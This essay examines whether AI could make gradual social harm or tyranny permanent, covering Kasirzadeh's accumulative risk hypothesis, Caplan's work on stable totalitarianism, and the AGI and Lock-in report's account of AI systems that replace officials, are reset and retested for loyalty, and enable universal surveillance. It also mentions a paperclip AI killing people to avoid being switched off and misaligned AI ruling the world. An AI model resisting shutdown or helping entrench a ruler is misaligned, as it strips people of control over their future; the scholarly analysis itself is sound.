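# Could AI make gradual harm to society permanent? The lock-in argument

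## Why gradual AI harm needs an account of permanence

The lock-in argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could make a bad state of society permanent. It belongs to the study of existential risk, in which philosophers and scientists ask what could permanently end humanity's prospects. Most AI scenarios in that field have been sudden, with a machine far more intelligent than any human escaping control and destroying its makers. Some writers now argue that smaller harms, such as mass surveillance, manipulation of opinion and the concentration of wealth and power, could add up to an equally serious disaster without killing everyone.

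Societies have recovered from tyranny, economic ruin and war before, so anyone who thinks that AI's smaller harms could be existential has to explain why society would not recover this time. Lock-in is the main explanation proposed. The economist Bryan Caplan set out an early version in a 2008 essay on totalitarianism, and philosophers and AI researchers have developed and disputed the idea since.

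### Existential catastrophe and its three forms

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that such a catastrophe will happen. The destruction need not be total. Ord includes cases where a few minor kinds of flourishing survive, or where some remote chance of recovery remains (quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). He leaves the exact threshold vague.

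Ord sorts these catastrophes by the lasting state they leave the world in. The three outcomes are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave examples of the last two. In the collapse, a large catastrophe destroys civilization and damages the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and have to live as foragers. In the dystopia, "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime takes over the whole globe and forces people into extremely constrained lives. Totalitarian rule is only the most familiar of the three kinds of dystopia Ord distinguishes.

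Neither example would qualify without permanence. Extinction needs no separate argument for permanence, because nobody is left to recover. A collapse or a tyranny leaves survivors, who can rebuild, revolt or outlive their rulers, and the event is existential only if they never succeed. For this reason, Ord treats "new dark ages", though terrible, as outside his subject. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), likewise count a stable global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe only if the world never escapes it.

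Permanence is hard to establish, even for people living through the event. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover, made possible by AI, that seems very likely to last forever. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, an observer shortly after the takeover cannot be sure that one has occurred, because the dictatorship may still turn out to be short-lived. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under such a definition, the takeover could qualify immediately if the chance of escape were small enough, but someone would still have to give a reason for thinking the chance is small.

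### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the idea of a gradual AI catastrophe a precise form in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which she posted in January 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Researchers had tended to treat existential risks from AI as a separate subject from its social or ethical risks, such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. As an example, she cites a 2023 interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and that he did not think they were "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that the kinds of harm that concern Gebru could themselves become existential.

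Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people to keep them from switching it off and turns everything within reach into paperclips, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse. She compares this process to climate change, in which minor emissions may add up to irreversible change.

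She cites Ord as holding the decisive view because he describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, but the label fits him only loosely. As Convergence Analysis points out, Ord also allows for slow catastrophes. He writes that present actions might "all but lock in" a climate disaster that arrives much later, and in such cases he says the catastrophe happens at the point of no return. A long accumulation of harm could also reach such a point. The two hypotheses differ over what causes the catastrophe and how quickly it unfolds, but both require the damage to be irreversible.

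Ord also connects social harm to existential risk. In the interview with Fitch, he described mass unemployment caused by AI as a risk factor, which may not destroy humanity's potential itself but leaves the world less able to deal with threats that could. Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim, that the accumulated harms and the trigger together cause the catastrophe.

To show how, she uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts interact to produce the behaviour of the whole. She follows a disruption through four stages. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The perturbation propagates to whatever depends on that model, as a power station's failure can spread through an electrical grid. The effects then compound, either because one system's faulty output becomes another's input or because a disturbance travels around a loop and comes back larger. At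 some threshold, a small further push may set off a catastrophic transition, in which the whole system changes abruptly from one state to another. Kasirzadeh compares this last stage to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

She applies the scheme to the economy, politics and the military. In one of her political loops, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance and control, which eventually weakens democratic institutions. A superintelligence would act on every part of society from a single source, whereas in the accumulative case many ordinary AI systems each disturb their own part. These disturbances interact and amplify one another, and as they accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself.

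#### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for the harms in the scenario's background: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By 2040, in this story, AI assistants and networked devices run much of daily life. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators, hijacked devices attack power grids, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as autocracies have adopted mass surveillance, and citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Surveillance systems also discriminate, often with no accountability. Automation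 has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and the world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

Society has not yet collapsed at this point. The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids across three continents at once, leaving billions of people without power. Already unstable financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow. Disinformation from before the blackout has left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in healthcare and communications also start to fail. Governments absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

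Kasirzadeh offers the figures as part of the story, not as forecasts. The scenario helps show how harms that look manageable one at a time could disable the means of dealing with the next one. For example, distrust matters far more in a blackout than on an ordinary day. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility, but the events in the scenario do not show why the survivors could not eventually repair the grids and start again.

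### The objection from past collapses

Kasirzadeh raises this difficulty as the first objection she considers. Civilizations have collapsed before, and people do not equate those collapses, however terrible, with extinction or unrecoverable collapse, so the argument needs a reason why a collapse caused by AI would be different.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is a single system, far more tightly connected than any past civilization. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and everyday life around the world. A collapse in one sector or region today could have rapid global effects that earlier collapses did not have.

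The reply is convincing about how far a collapse would spread, but the objection was about recovery. A disaster can reach every country and still be temporary. COVID-19, for example, disrupted nearly the whole world within months, and most of the economies it hit were growing again within two years.

Financial crises are a similar case. In a commentary on AI survival that takes up Kasirzadeh's distinction, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh treats them as the paradigm of accumulated fragility. No single powerful bank causes one. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and for a long time nothing went wrong because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Because banks weren't failing, there was also little pressure for stricter rules. Eventually the system could no longer absorb a shock. This history supports the first half of the accumulative hypothesis,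 the slow and unnoticed loss of resilience. The aftermath supports the objector, since central banks survived the crisis and made wider use of stress tests, which measure how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

Kasirzadeh is not alone in inferring permanence from connection. The publisher's summary of *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse by Luke Kemp (2025), describes today's systems as so fast, complex and interconnected that a future collapse would likely be "global, swift and irreversible". If systems are like this, it follows fairly naturally that a collapse would be global and swift, but the claim that it would be irreversible needs a separate argument.

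The part of Kasirzadeh's account that comes closest to explaining permanence is her claim that society loses its capacity for self-correction as harms accumulate. This helps explain why things get worse before the trigger and why the response to the trigger fails, but it is much less help in explaining why society would not recover in the centuries afterwards. The feedback loops that weakened society depended on working infrastructure. Automated trading needs markets, and deepfakes and mass surveillance need electricity and networks. A collapse deep enough to end civilization would stop most of these loops, so something else would have to keep the survivors from rebuilding.

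A defender might point out that earlier collapses were local, so neighbouring societies preserved knowledge and could trade with the survivors or resettle the land. A global collapse would leave no such neighbours, which would probably slow recovery. But this does not show that recovery would never come, since humans first built civilization without outside help. Ord's example of unrecoverable collapse also includes an environment too ruined to support rebuilding. The wars or engineered pathogens in the MISTER scenario might do that much damage, but the case for permanence would then depend on the damage, and Kasirzadeh does not develop that argument.

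Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker reading of the accumulative hypothesis, on which accumulated AI harms pose a catastrophic risk but not necessarily an existential one. Her argument supports this reading much better. Her main practical proposal, a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, would still be worth having to guard against a collapse that lasted thirty years. But the weaker reading cannot support the claim that gradual harm belongs in the same category as extinction.

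### Lock-in as the missing step

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a lock-in as an event that resolves much of a notable uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future. After the event, only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. A lock-in isn't necessarily bad. Human extinction is one by this definition, but a lasting guarantee of basic human rights might be one too. Other writers define the term differently, some by whether anyone can still change course.

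*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. If Stalin had been able to train an AGI in the 1950s to imitate him very closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. The copies would not age, and no general or policeman would have views of his own. MacAskill argues that such a regime could continue indefinitely unless someone from outside interfered.

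The example depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, whether good or bad. Researchers usually discuss alignment as protection against AI that escapes human control, but here it protects the dictator. One ordinary way regimes change is that the people who carry out orders stop wanting to. If the copies share Stalin's goals, this regime can't change that way.

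This reason differs in kind from any in Kasirzadeh's reply because it identifies something that would resist change for as long as it kept working. It also leads to a different outcome. The accumulative hypothesis ends in society's collapse, whereas Stalin's copies would need a functioning society and would produce a permanent dystopia. Several of the MISTER harms fit this outcome at least as well as they fit collapse, since a lasting tyranny could use surveillance, manipulation and extreme concentration of wealth. Using lock-in to complete Kasirzadeh's argument therefore requires changing it, so that accumulated harm puts a stable power in control of society before that harm causes collapse.

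The amended argument can fail in two ways. AI may be unable to make a bad state last despite everything that has ended bad states in the past. Or it may be that neither accumulated harm nor the slow loss of human influence that some writers call gradual disempowerment leads to a lasting bad state.

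## Totalitarian rule and unrecoverable dystopia, 2008 to 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection mostly by natural scientists on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Caplan's chapter, "The totalitarian threat", covers a political danger. He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human nature, turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. Most people don't want to change that much, so the regime relies on terror, a single party with an all-embracing ideology, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Caplan treats ordinary authoritarian government, which has often proved durable, as a separate case.

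### Why the twentieth-century regimes fell

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's survived for less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If something in totalitarian rule always brings it down, it poses little long-term danger, but if the world was just lucky, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. He admits that there are few cases to study, since the Soviet bloc countries fell together and count as roughly one observation.

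George Orwell's novel *1984* lists four ways for a ruling group to lose power: foreign conquest, popular revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and a loss of its own will to govern. Caplan thinks the loss of will has mattered most in history. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and, in Caplan's view, could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their successors then softened the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng largely privatised farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of his control.

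Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because their new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. He rejects the common explanation that the systems did not work, because Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the existence of freer countries was the most important reason for the leaders' change of attitude. Senior officials saw more of the outside world than anyone else in their societies, and they could see that people there were richer and happier. This creates what Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. Contact with freer countries erodes the next generation of leaders' commitment to the system, but a regime that cuts off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, has trouble learning from others and falls behind, until its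 neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

Economic failure matters more in this account than Caplan allows. It may not have brought the regimes down through revolt, but the contrast with richer countries demoralised their officials. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, because a regime with no richer neighbours would avoid the contrast however badly its economy performed. North Korea fits his account fairly well. The careers charity 80,000 Hours counts 76 years of Kim family rule in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Power has passed within the family twice, despite a far richer country next door. Caplan expected isolation to preserve a regime for a few generations, as it has so far in North Korea.

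### What could make the next one last

The obvious way out of the dilemma is a world with no free countries. Under a single totalitarian world government, officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. The state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens us". A few totalitarian states dividing the world between them, as in *1984*, would be almost as stable, although any one of them might split up or liberalise.

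Technology could also solve the problem of succession. Better surveillance, however, is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", Caplan writes, though it would help a regime root out dissent. Totalitarian states were already very stable as long as their leaders stayed committed, and after Stalin the Soviet authorities kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret doubters inside the party ended the system, and cameras aimed at the public would not expose them. Caplan worries more about brain scans that could detect such doubters, drugs that make people docile, and genetic screening or engineering for obedience. He also worries about medicine that keeps a dictator alive.

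If Caplan is right, mass surveillance of the public does much less to make a regime permanent than its place among the accumulating AI harms suggests. 80,000 Hours give it more weight. They count internal resistance, foreign competition and succession among the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes, and they think surveillance could make resistance movements nearly impossible to build. The two views are closer on AI that judges loyalty. A ruler could use the lie detection that 80,000 Hours discuss on his own ministers, for the same purpose as Caplan's brain scans, or avoid the problem of disloyal ministers by replacing them with AI.

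#### Dictators who do not age

Caplan wrote that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. He later put the chance for Stalin at 80%, according to the podcast interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). In the interview, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age changes the chance of losing power at any given time, and then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age. On average, they ruled only four years longer than the usual twelve or so. *AGI and Lock-in* later cited the result.

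The gain is small because relatively few dictators die of natural causes. Most lose power to ambitious people around them. The risk of losing power is high at first, drops as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and then climbs slowly, partly because of age. However, the figure may understate what a cure for ageing would do now. Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

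A commenter in the online discussion *Against immortality* raises the more serious objection that the average is the wrong thing to measure. The danger comes from the few dictators who would keep power for a very long time, and one ageless Stalin would barely change an average taken over many short-lived juntas.

But even an ageless Stalin might not last 1,000 years. An 80% chance of ruling from 1953 to 2018 corresponds to a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year. If that risk stayed constant, his chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about 3%. For a dictator with an average rule of sixteen years, the yearly risk is around 6% and the chance of lasting 1,000 years is practically zero. Longer life could give the worst rulers extra decades or centuries, but to rule on Caplan's timescale they would also need something that made rivals, accidents and changes of mind far less dangerous. Caplan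 says that if people lived forever, stable totalitarianism would become only "a little more likely".

### How likely is it?

Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more. He calls this a guess and gives a number because it makes disagreement clearer. He also says how the probability would change under certain conditions.

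| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Control of genetic screening changes Caplan's estimate about threefold, while the number of countries changes it 250-fold. He mainly fears political unification, but his figures for it do not fit his text very well. He gives a 25% chance of lasting tyranny under a single world state and a 5% chance overall, so the chance of a single world state can be at most 20%. Yet he writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". He may have meant a looser union that leaves separate countries in place. If he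 meant a single state, and thought it more likely than not, his overall estimate should have been above 12%.

The chapter mentions AI only in a footnote. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that the leading country could keep its monopoly for long enough. His estimate therefore gives very little weight to this route, which is the one later writers worry about most. He also didn't want anyone to panic, and wrote on the economics blog Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

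80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate of about 0.3% for roughly the next century. This is the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The last guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, but it says the chance could be much higher or lower. If it were 50%, the total would be about 3%.

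The gap between 5% and 0.3% is smaller than it looks, because Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years and the 80,000 Hours figure covers one century. A risk of 0.3% per century adds up to about 3% over ten centuries. The estimates also cover different events, since Caplan requires a world government but only a thousand years of rule, whereas 80,000 Hours requires indefinite rule but includes a regime that permanently controls just one large country. The two estimates do not really conflict, and both rest mainly on informed judgement.

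### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which Caplan uses as an epigraph, shows only one way civilization could survive in a worthless form. Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. His scheme is described in the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible.

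In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on everyone else. *1984* is the standard fictional case, and North Korea is arguably a real one, limited to a single country. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but nobody can escape it by acting alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. The system survives because each person obeys for fear of the others.

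A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants support and so would not try to escape. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling.

Surveillance and concentrated power fit best into the enforced kind, where a ruling group uses AI to watch and control a population that would otherwise remove it. But AI could also produce the others. Governments might hand military decisions to AI systems that none of them trusts, because any country that refused would fall behind its rivals. If they could never agree to stop, the result would be an undesired dystopia. A regime that shaped what people learned and believed could end up with willing subjects.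 Caplan notes that a docile population would allow totalitarian rule with much less violence, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

These differences affect how each kind might end. An enforced dystopia lasts only while its rulers are able and willing to suppress their subjects, which is why succession matters so much to Caplan. An undesired one could end as soon as people found a way to act together. A desired one might be the most stable, since people would choose to keep it even in a free vote.

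### When a tyranny counts as existential

Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. A tyranny of 1,000 years would be dreadful, but it would take up only 0.1% of that time. Nearly all of humanity's future would still lie ahead, so the tyranny Caplan describes is existential in Ord's sense only if humanity could never recover from it. Caplan's 5% covers every regime that lasts 1,000 years or more, including any that never fall. That makes it an upper limit on his probability of a permanent world tyranny arising in that period, but we can't work out from it how much lower that probability is.

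A short totalitarian regime could have permanent effects, so duration alone is a poor measure of the harm a regime does. Caplan points out that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government with the same failings might miss an approaching disaster, and nobody outside it could prevent that disaster. If it led humanity to extinction in its fiftieth year, it would have destroyed far more than a regime that ruled for a thousand years and then fell.

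The share of value lost is closer to what Ord means. He requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone", and the misery of a temporary tyranny would rarely be enough to cause that by itself. If a million good years are equally valuable, each of the 1,000 bad years would have to be about a thousand times as bad as a good year is good to cancel them out. This test also excludes some permanent harms. A regime that held one large country forever while the rest of the world flourished would condemn a great many people to live under it, but most of the future's value could survive. Convergence Analysis would class that as a lasting but not existential change for the worse.

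The value test is hard to apply while events are unfolding, because nobody can calculate the value of the next million years in advance. People can at least ask whether anyone is still able to reverse the situation. If a later government could dismantle a surveillance system, or voters, courts or soldiers could still remove a powerful clique, an existential catastrophe has not yet happened, however oppressive life has become. Irreversibility alone is not enough, since many irreversible changes are minor. Entrenched surveillance or concentrated power would count as existential only if it destroyed most of the future's value and left almost no prospect of recovery. Otherwise, Ord's category of risk factor describes it better.

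A gradual process could meet that standard, even on Kasirzadeh's reading of Ord, since a catastrophe can be decisive without being sudden. Suppose that over eighty years of growing surveillance and weakening elections, the chance that a society ever recovers its freedom falls from 90% to 1%. No single year would look like a catastrophe, but at some point the society would have lost nearly all hope of recovery. Ord draws a comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child, which may do long-term damage even though nobody suffers at once. The practical difficulty is that a society sliding towards the threshold may have no obvious moment at which to resist.

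### Whose idea of value?

Anyone who claims that most of the future's value is gone has to decide what would have made the future valuable. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that the leading definitions of existential risk assume the moral outlook of a small, unrepresentative group that expects much of the future's value to come from advanced technology. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and to make judgements about risk more democratic.

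Some of Ord's examples are open to this criticism. He counts an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition. A community that valued a modest and stable way of life might consider that decision wise. The EA Forum entry notes that what counts as a dystopia also depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, a world permanently fixed at the living standards of today's most privileged people could be a dystopia, because it falls far short of what was achievable.

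Ord partly answers this. He deliberately leaves open how possible futures determine humanity's potential, and he says his focus on humanity does not mean that only humans count, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* records. He also proposes that once humanity is safe, it should begin a "Long Reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which people would publicly discuss what to do with the future before committing to a course. This would leave much of the moral question to people not yet born. The proposal isn't neutral, since someone who believes a religion has already revealed the right way to live has little reason to wait.

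The objection is much weaker against a permanent world tyranny than against stagnant or contented worlds, whose inhabitants might reasonably deny that anything has gone wrong. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a regime of terror is bad, and one that never ended would also prevent everyone, including its critics' descendants, from acting on any other idea.

### Surveillance as a safeguard

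Some existential risks might call for more surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions, which he calls black balls, that would destroy civilization under its present institutions. One could be a biological technology that lets a single malicious user start a pandemic and kill billions. If such inventions lie ahead, Bostrom argues, preventing catastrophe may require intensive policing and effective global governance. 80,000 Hours stresses that this argument is conditional and that it is a mistake to read it as a call for a global surveillance state.

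The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* disputes that the danger of a pandemic justifies mass surveillance. Surveillance would help only if governments used it to stop the pandemic and did not do greater harm with it afterwards, and the essay considers both unlikely under familiar forms of government. Very good vaccines might protect people without surveillance.

Caplan warned in 2008 that efforts to keep humanity safe could lead to tyranny. Countries might unite against climate change or some other danger, perhaps by giving real power to a global environmental agency, and the resulting world government might later turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. He thought unification could be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. Bostrom suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian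 one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might later turn totalitarian. He conceded that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action.

Whether a world government is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how long the tyranny would last. Caplan estimates that uniting the world would raise the chance of a tyranny lasting at least 1,000 years from 0.1% to 25%. If that tyranny never ended and was as bad as extinction, a world government would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth it. If the tyranny always fell after 1,000 years of no value, and humanity then had the rest of a million-year future, a cut of about 0.025 points would be enough.

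## The case that AGI makes lock-in possible, 2022

How long a tyranny lasts depends on its yearly risk of falling. If that risk stays at 1%, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.00007%, which is about 14,000 times lower.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. (Forethought's web version is dated October 2023.) They don't assume superintelligence or argue that anyone will set up such an institution, and they think the necessary technology might come some time after AGI.

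*AGI and Lock-in* only briefly discusses how likely lock-in is. It notes that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 63% over 1,000 years. This argument works only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink, and it leaves open whether the stable state would be a good one. The paper also suggests a motive for leaders to seek stability, since AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that they would need far more stable institutions just to keep power for their natural lifespans.

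### Two definitions of lock-in

Ord describes lock-in as a point when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". That wording requires a decision about whose abilities count, so *AGI and Lock-in* instead defines lock-in in terms of how much uncertainty about the future remains. Suppose AI officials run a country and their makers have built them to dislike any change to its constitution. They have the power to change it but will never want to. Change is easy in one sense, yet there is no uncertainty about whether it will happen.

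The paper acknowledges that its definition of lock-in doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions from a society that has thought for centuries and is still willing to change its mind, though unlikely to. Those two cases are very different morally. But for a tyranny run by AI, the definition is more useful than asking whether anyone could still reverse the situation, because the only ones able to might be machines that never would do so.

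### Storing values and keeping them intact

A lasting institution first needs a record of its goals that covers situations its founders never imagined. Written texts do this poorly. The Bible, for example, contains too little detail for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. A digital mind could answer such questions directly. It might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders about difficult cases. Whenever the rules were unclear, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it to judge. The stored goal could be democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion.

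Digital storage also allows error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies of the data and use the value that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of having a given bit wrong, the chance that most copies have it wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The same approach works for calculations, and the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

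These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If a single flaw makes all the copies fail together 1% of the time, the majority is also wrong 1% of the time, no matter how many copies there are. Error correction also doesn't prevent changes that happen while the computer is working properly, such as an AI abandoning its goal after reading a persuasive argument.

### AI in place of officials and soldiers

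AI systems aligned with the institution's goal could replace its officials and soldiers, as copies of Stalin do in MacAskill's example. Nobody would be left to join a coup, and no successor with different views could take over, which was Caplan's main concern.

Using AGI to lock in an institution's values requires a solution to the alignment problem, which researchers did not have in 2022 and do not have now. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that solving a fairly easy version would be enough. The systems need not be smarter than people, and their values need only be close to those of the institution's founders. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any competing AI and spend as much as it liked on studying its own.

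The institution gains that last advantage only after it has become dominant. A government still competing with others would have to rely on AI before it had time for such caution. The authors recognise this danger, and expect that if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, misaligned AI will end up ruling the world, rather than ordinary politics returning.

#### Resetting and retesting

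Even a well-aligned AI might not stay that way. Its job requires it to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new experience could shift them. Its understanding of the concepts in its goal might also change, so an AI told to preserve democracy could gradually come to interpret "democracy" differently.

The proposed remedy is to give power to AI systems that have had little opportunity to change. For short tasks, the institution would repeatedly reset an AI to an earlier, tested state. An AI working as a researcher or engineer needs longer experience, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would supervise it and approve each new design. Other systems would retest its loyalty in simulated crises and inspect its internal computations. For important decisions, several copies could hear the evidence in different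 orders and then vote.

Voting among copies of an AI system removes random drift, but copies with the same training might all respond to the same argument in the same way. "AGI and Lock-in" describes drastic ways an institution could guard against this. The institution could use weak AI systems to recognise such an argument and keep everyone else from encountering it. It could also stop philosophical inquiry altogether, or technological progress as well. Even an incoherent set of values could then survive, because nobody would be allowed to examine it.

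The paper acknowledges that some of these methods would be seriously wrong if AI systems have feelings, but an unscrupulous ruler might use them anyway. It concludes that it is "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

### Surviving disasters and opponents

An institution made of software could keep copies of everything it needed all over the world, so only a global event could destroy it. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for existential risk from natural disasters this century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years, so the institution would need to be hardier than humanity is now. It probably could be. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but an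 AI civilization could run on nuclear power for a few years. It would also be immune to disease.

People are the other threat. Here the argument assumes a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power and aims to keep it. It could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than its opponents. It would have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Since AI systems would already have replaced officials and soldiers, the public would be the main human threat left, so surveillance plays a larger role here than in Caplan's account.

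#### The cost of a watcher for everyone

In the most extreme version, one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, eight high-end AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the authors estimated that together they had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, one watcher would have cost about $87,600 a year. A 100-fold drop in price would reduce this to $876. At the historical rates the authors cite, 6-fold to 300-fold a decade, this drop would take about 8 to 26 years.

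For a more recent comparison, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* prices GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At the model's August 2026 speed of 90 tokens a second, nonstop output would cost about $1.43 an hour.

| Watcher | Cost per hour | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
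| Chips at 2022 prices | $10 | $87,600 | about $700 trillion |
| GLM-5.3, output only | $1.43 | about $12,500 | about $100 trillion |
| Chips after a 100-fold price fall | $0.10 | $876 | about $7 trillion |

The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so an AI watcher for every person was impossible in 2022 and would still be ruinous at the GLM-5.3 price. That price also excludes the cost of processing what the watcher sees and hears, and GLM-5.3 can't do everything a human guard can. After a 100-fold fall in price, universal surveillance would cost about as much as a very large government programme. A real regime would probably pay much less, since it could use cheap systems to flag suspicious behaviour and expensive ones only for the flagged cases.

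The authors worry more about hacking than about cost. In a centralised world, a single attack might affect the whole world. Storing identical copies in many places protects against earthquakes much better than against hackers, because every copy would have the same security flaw.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have identified every possible source of change.

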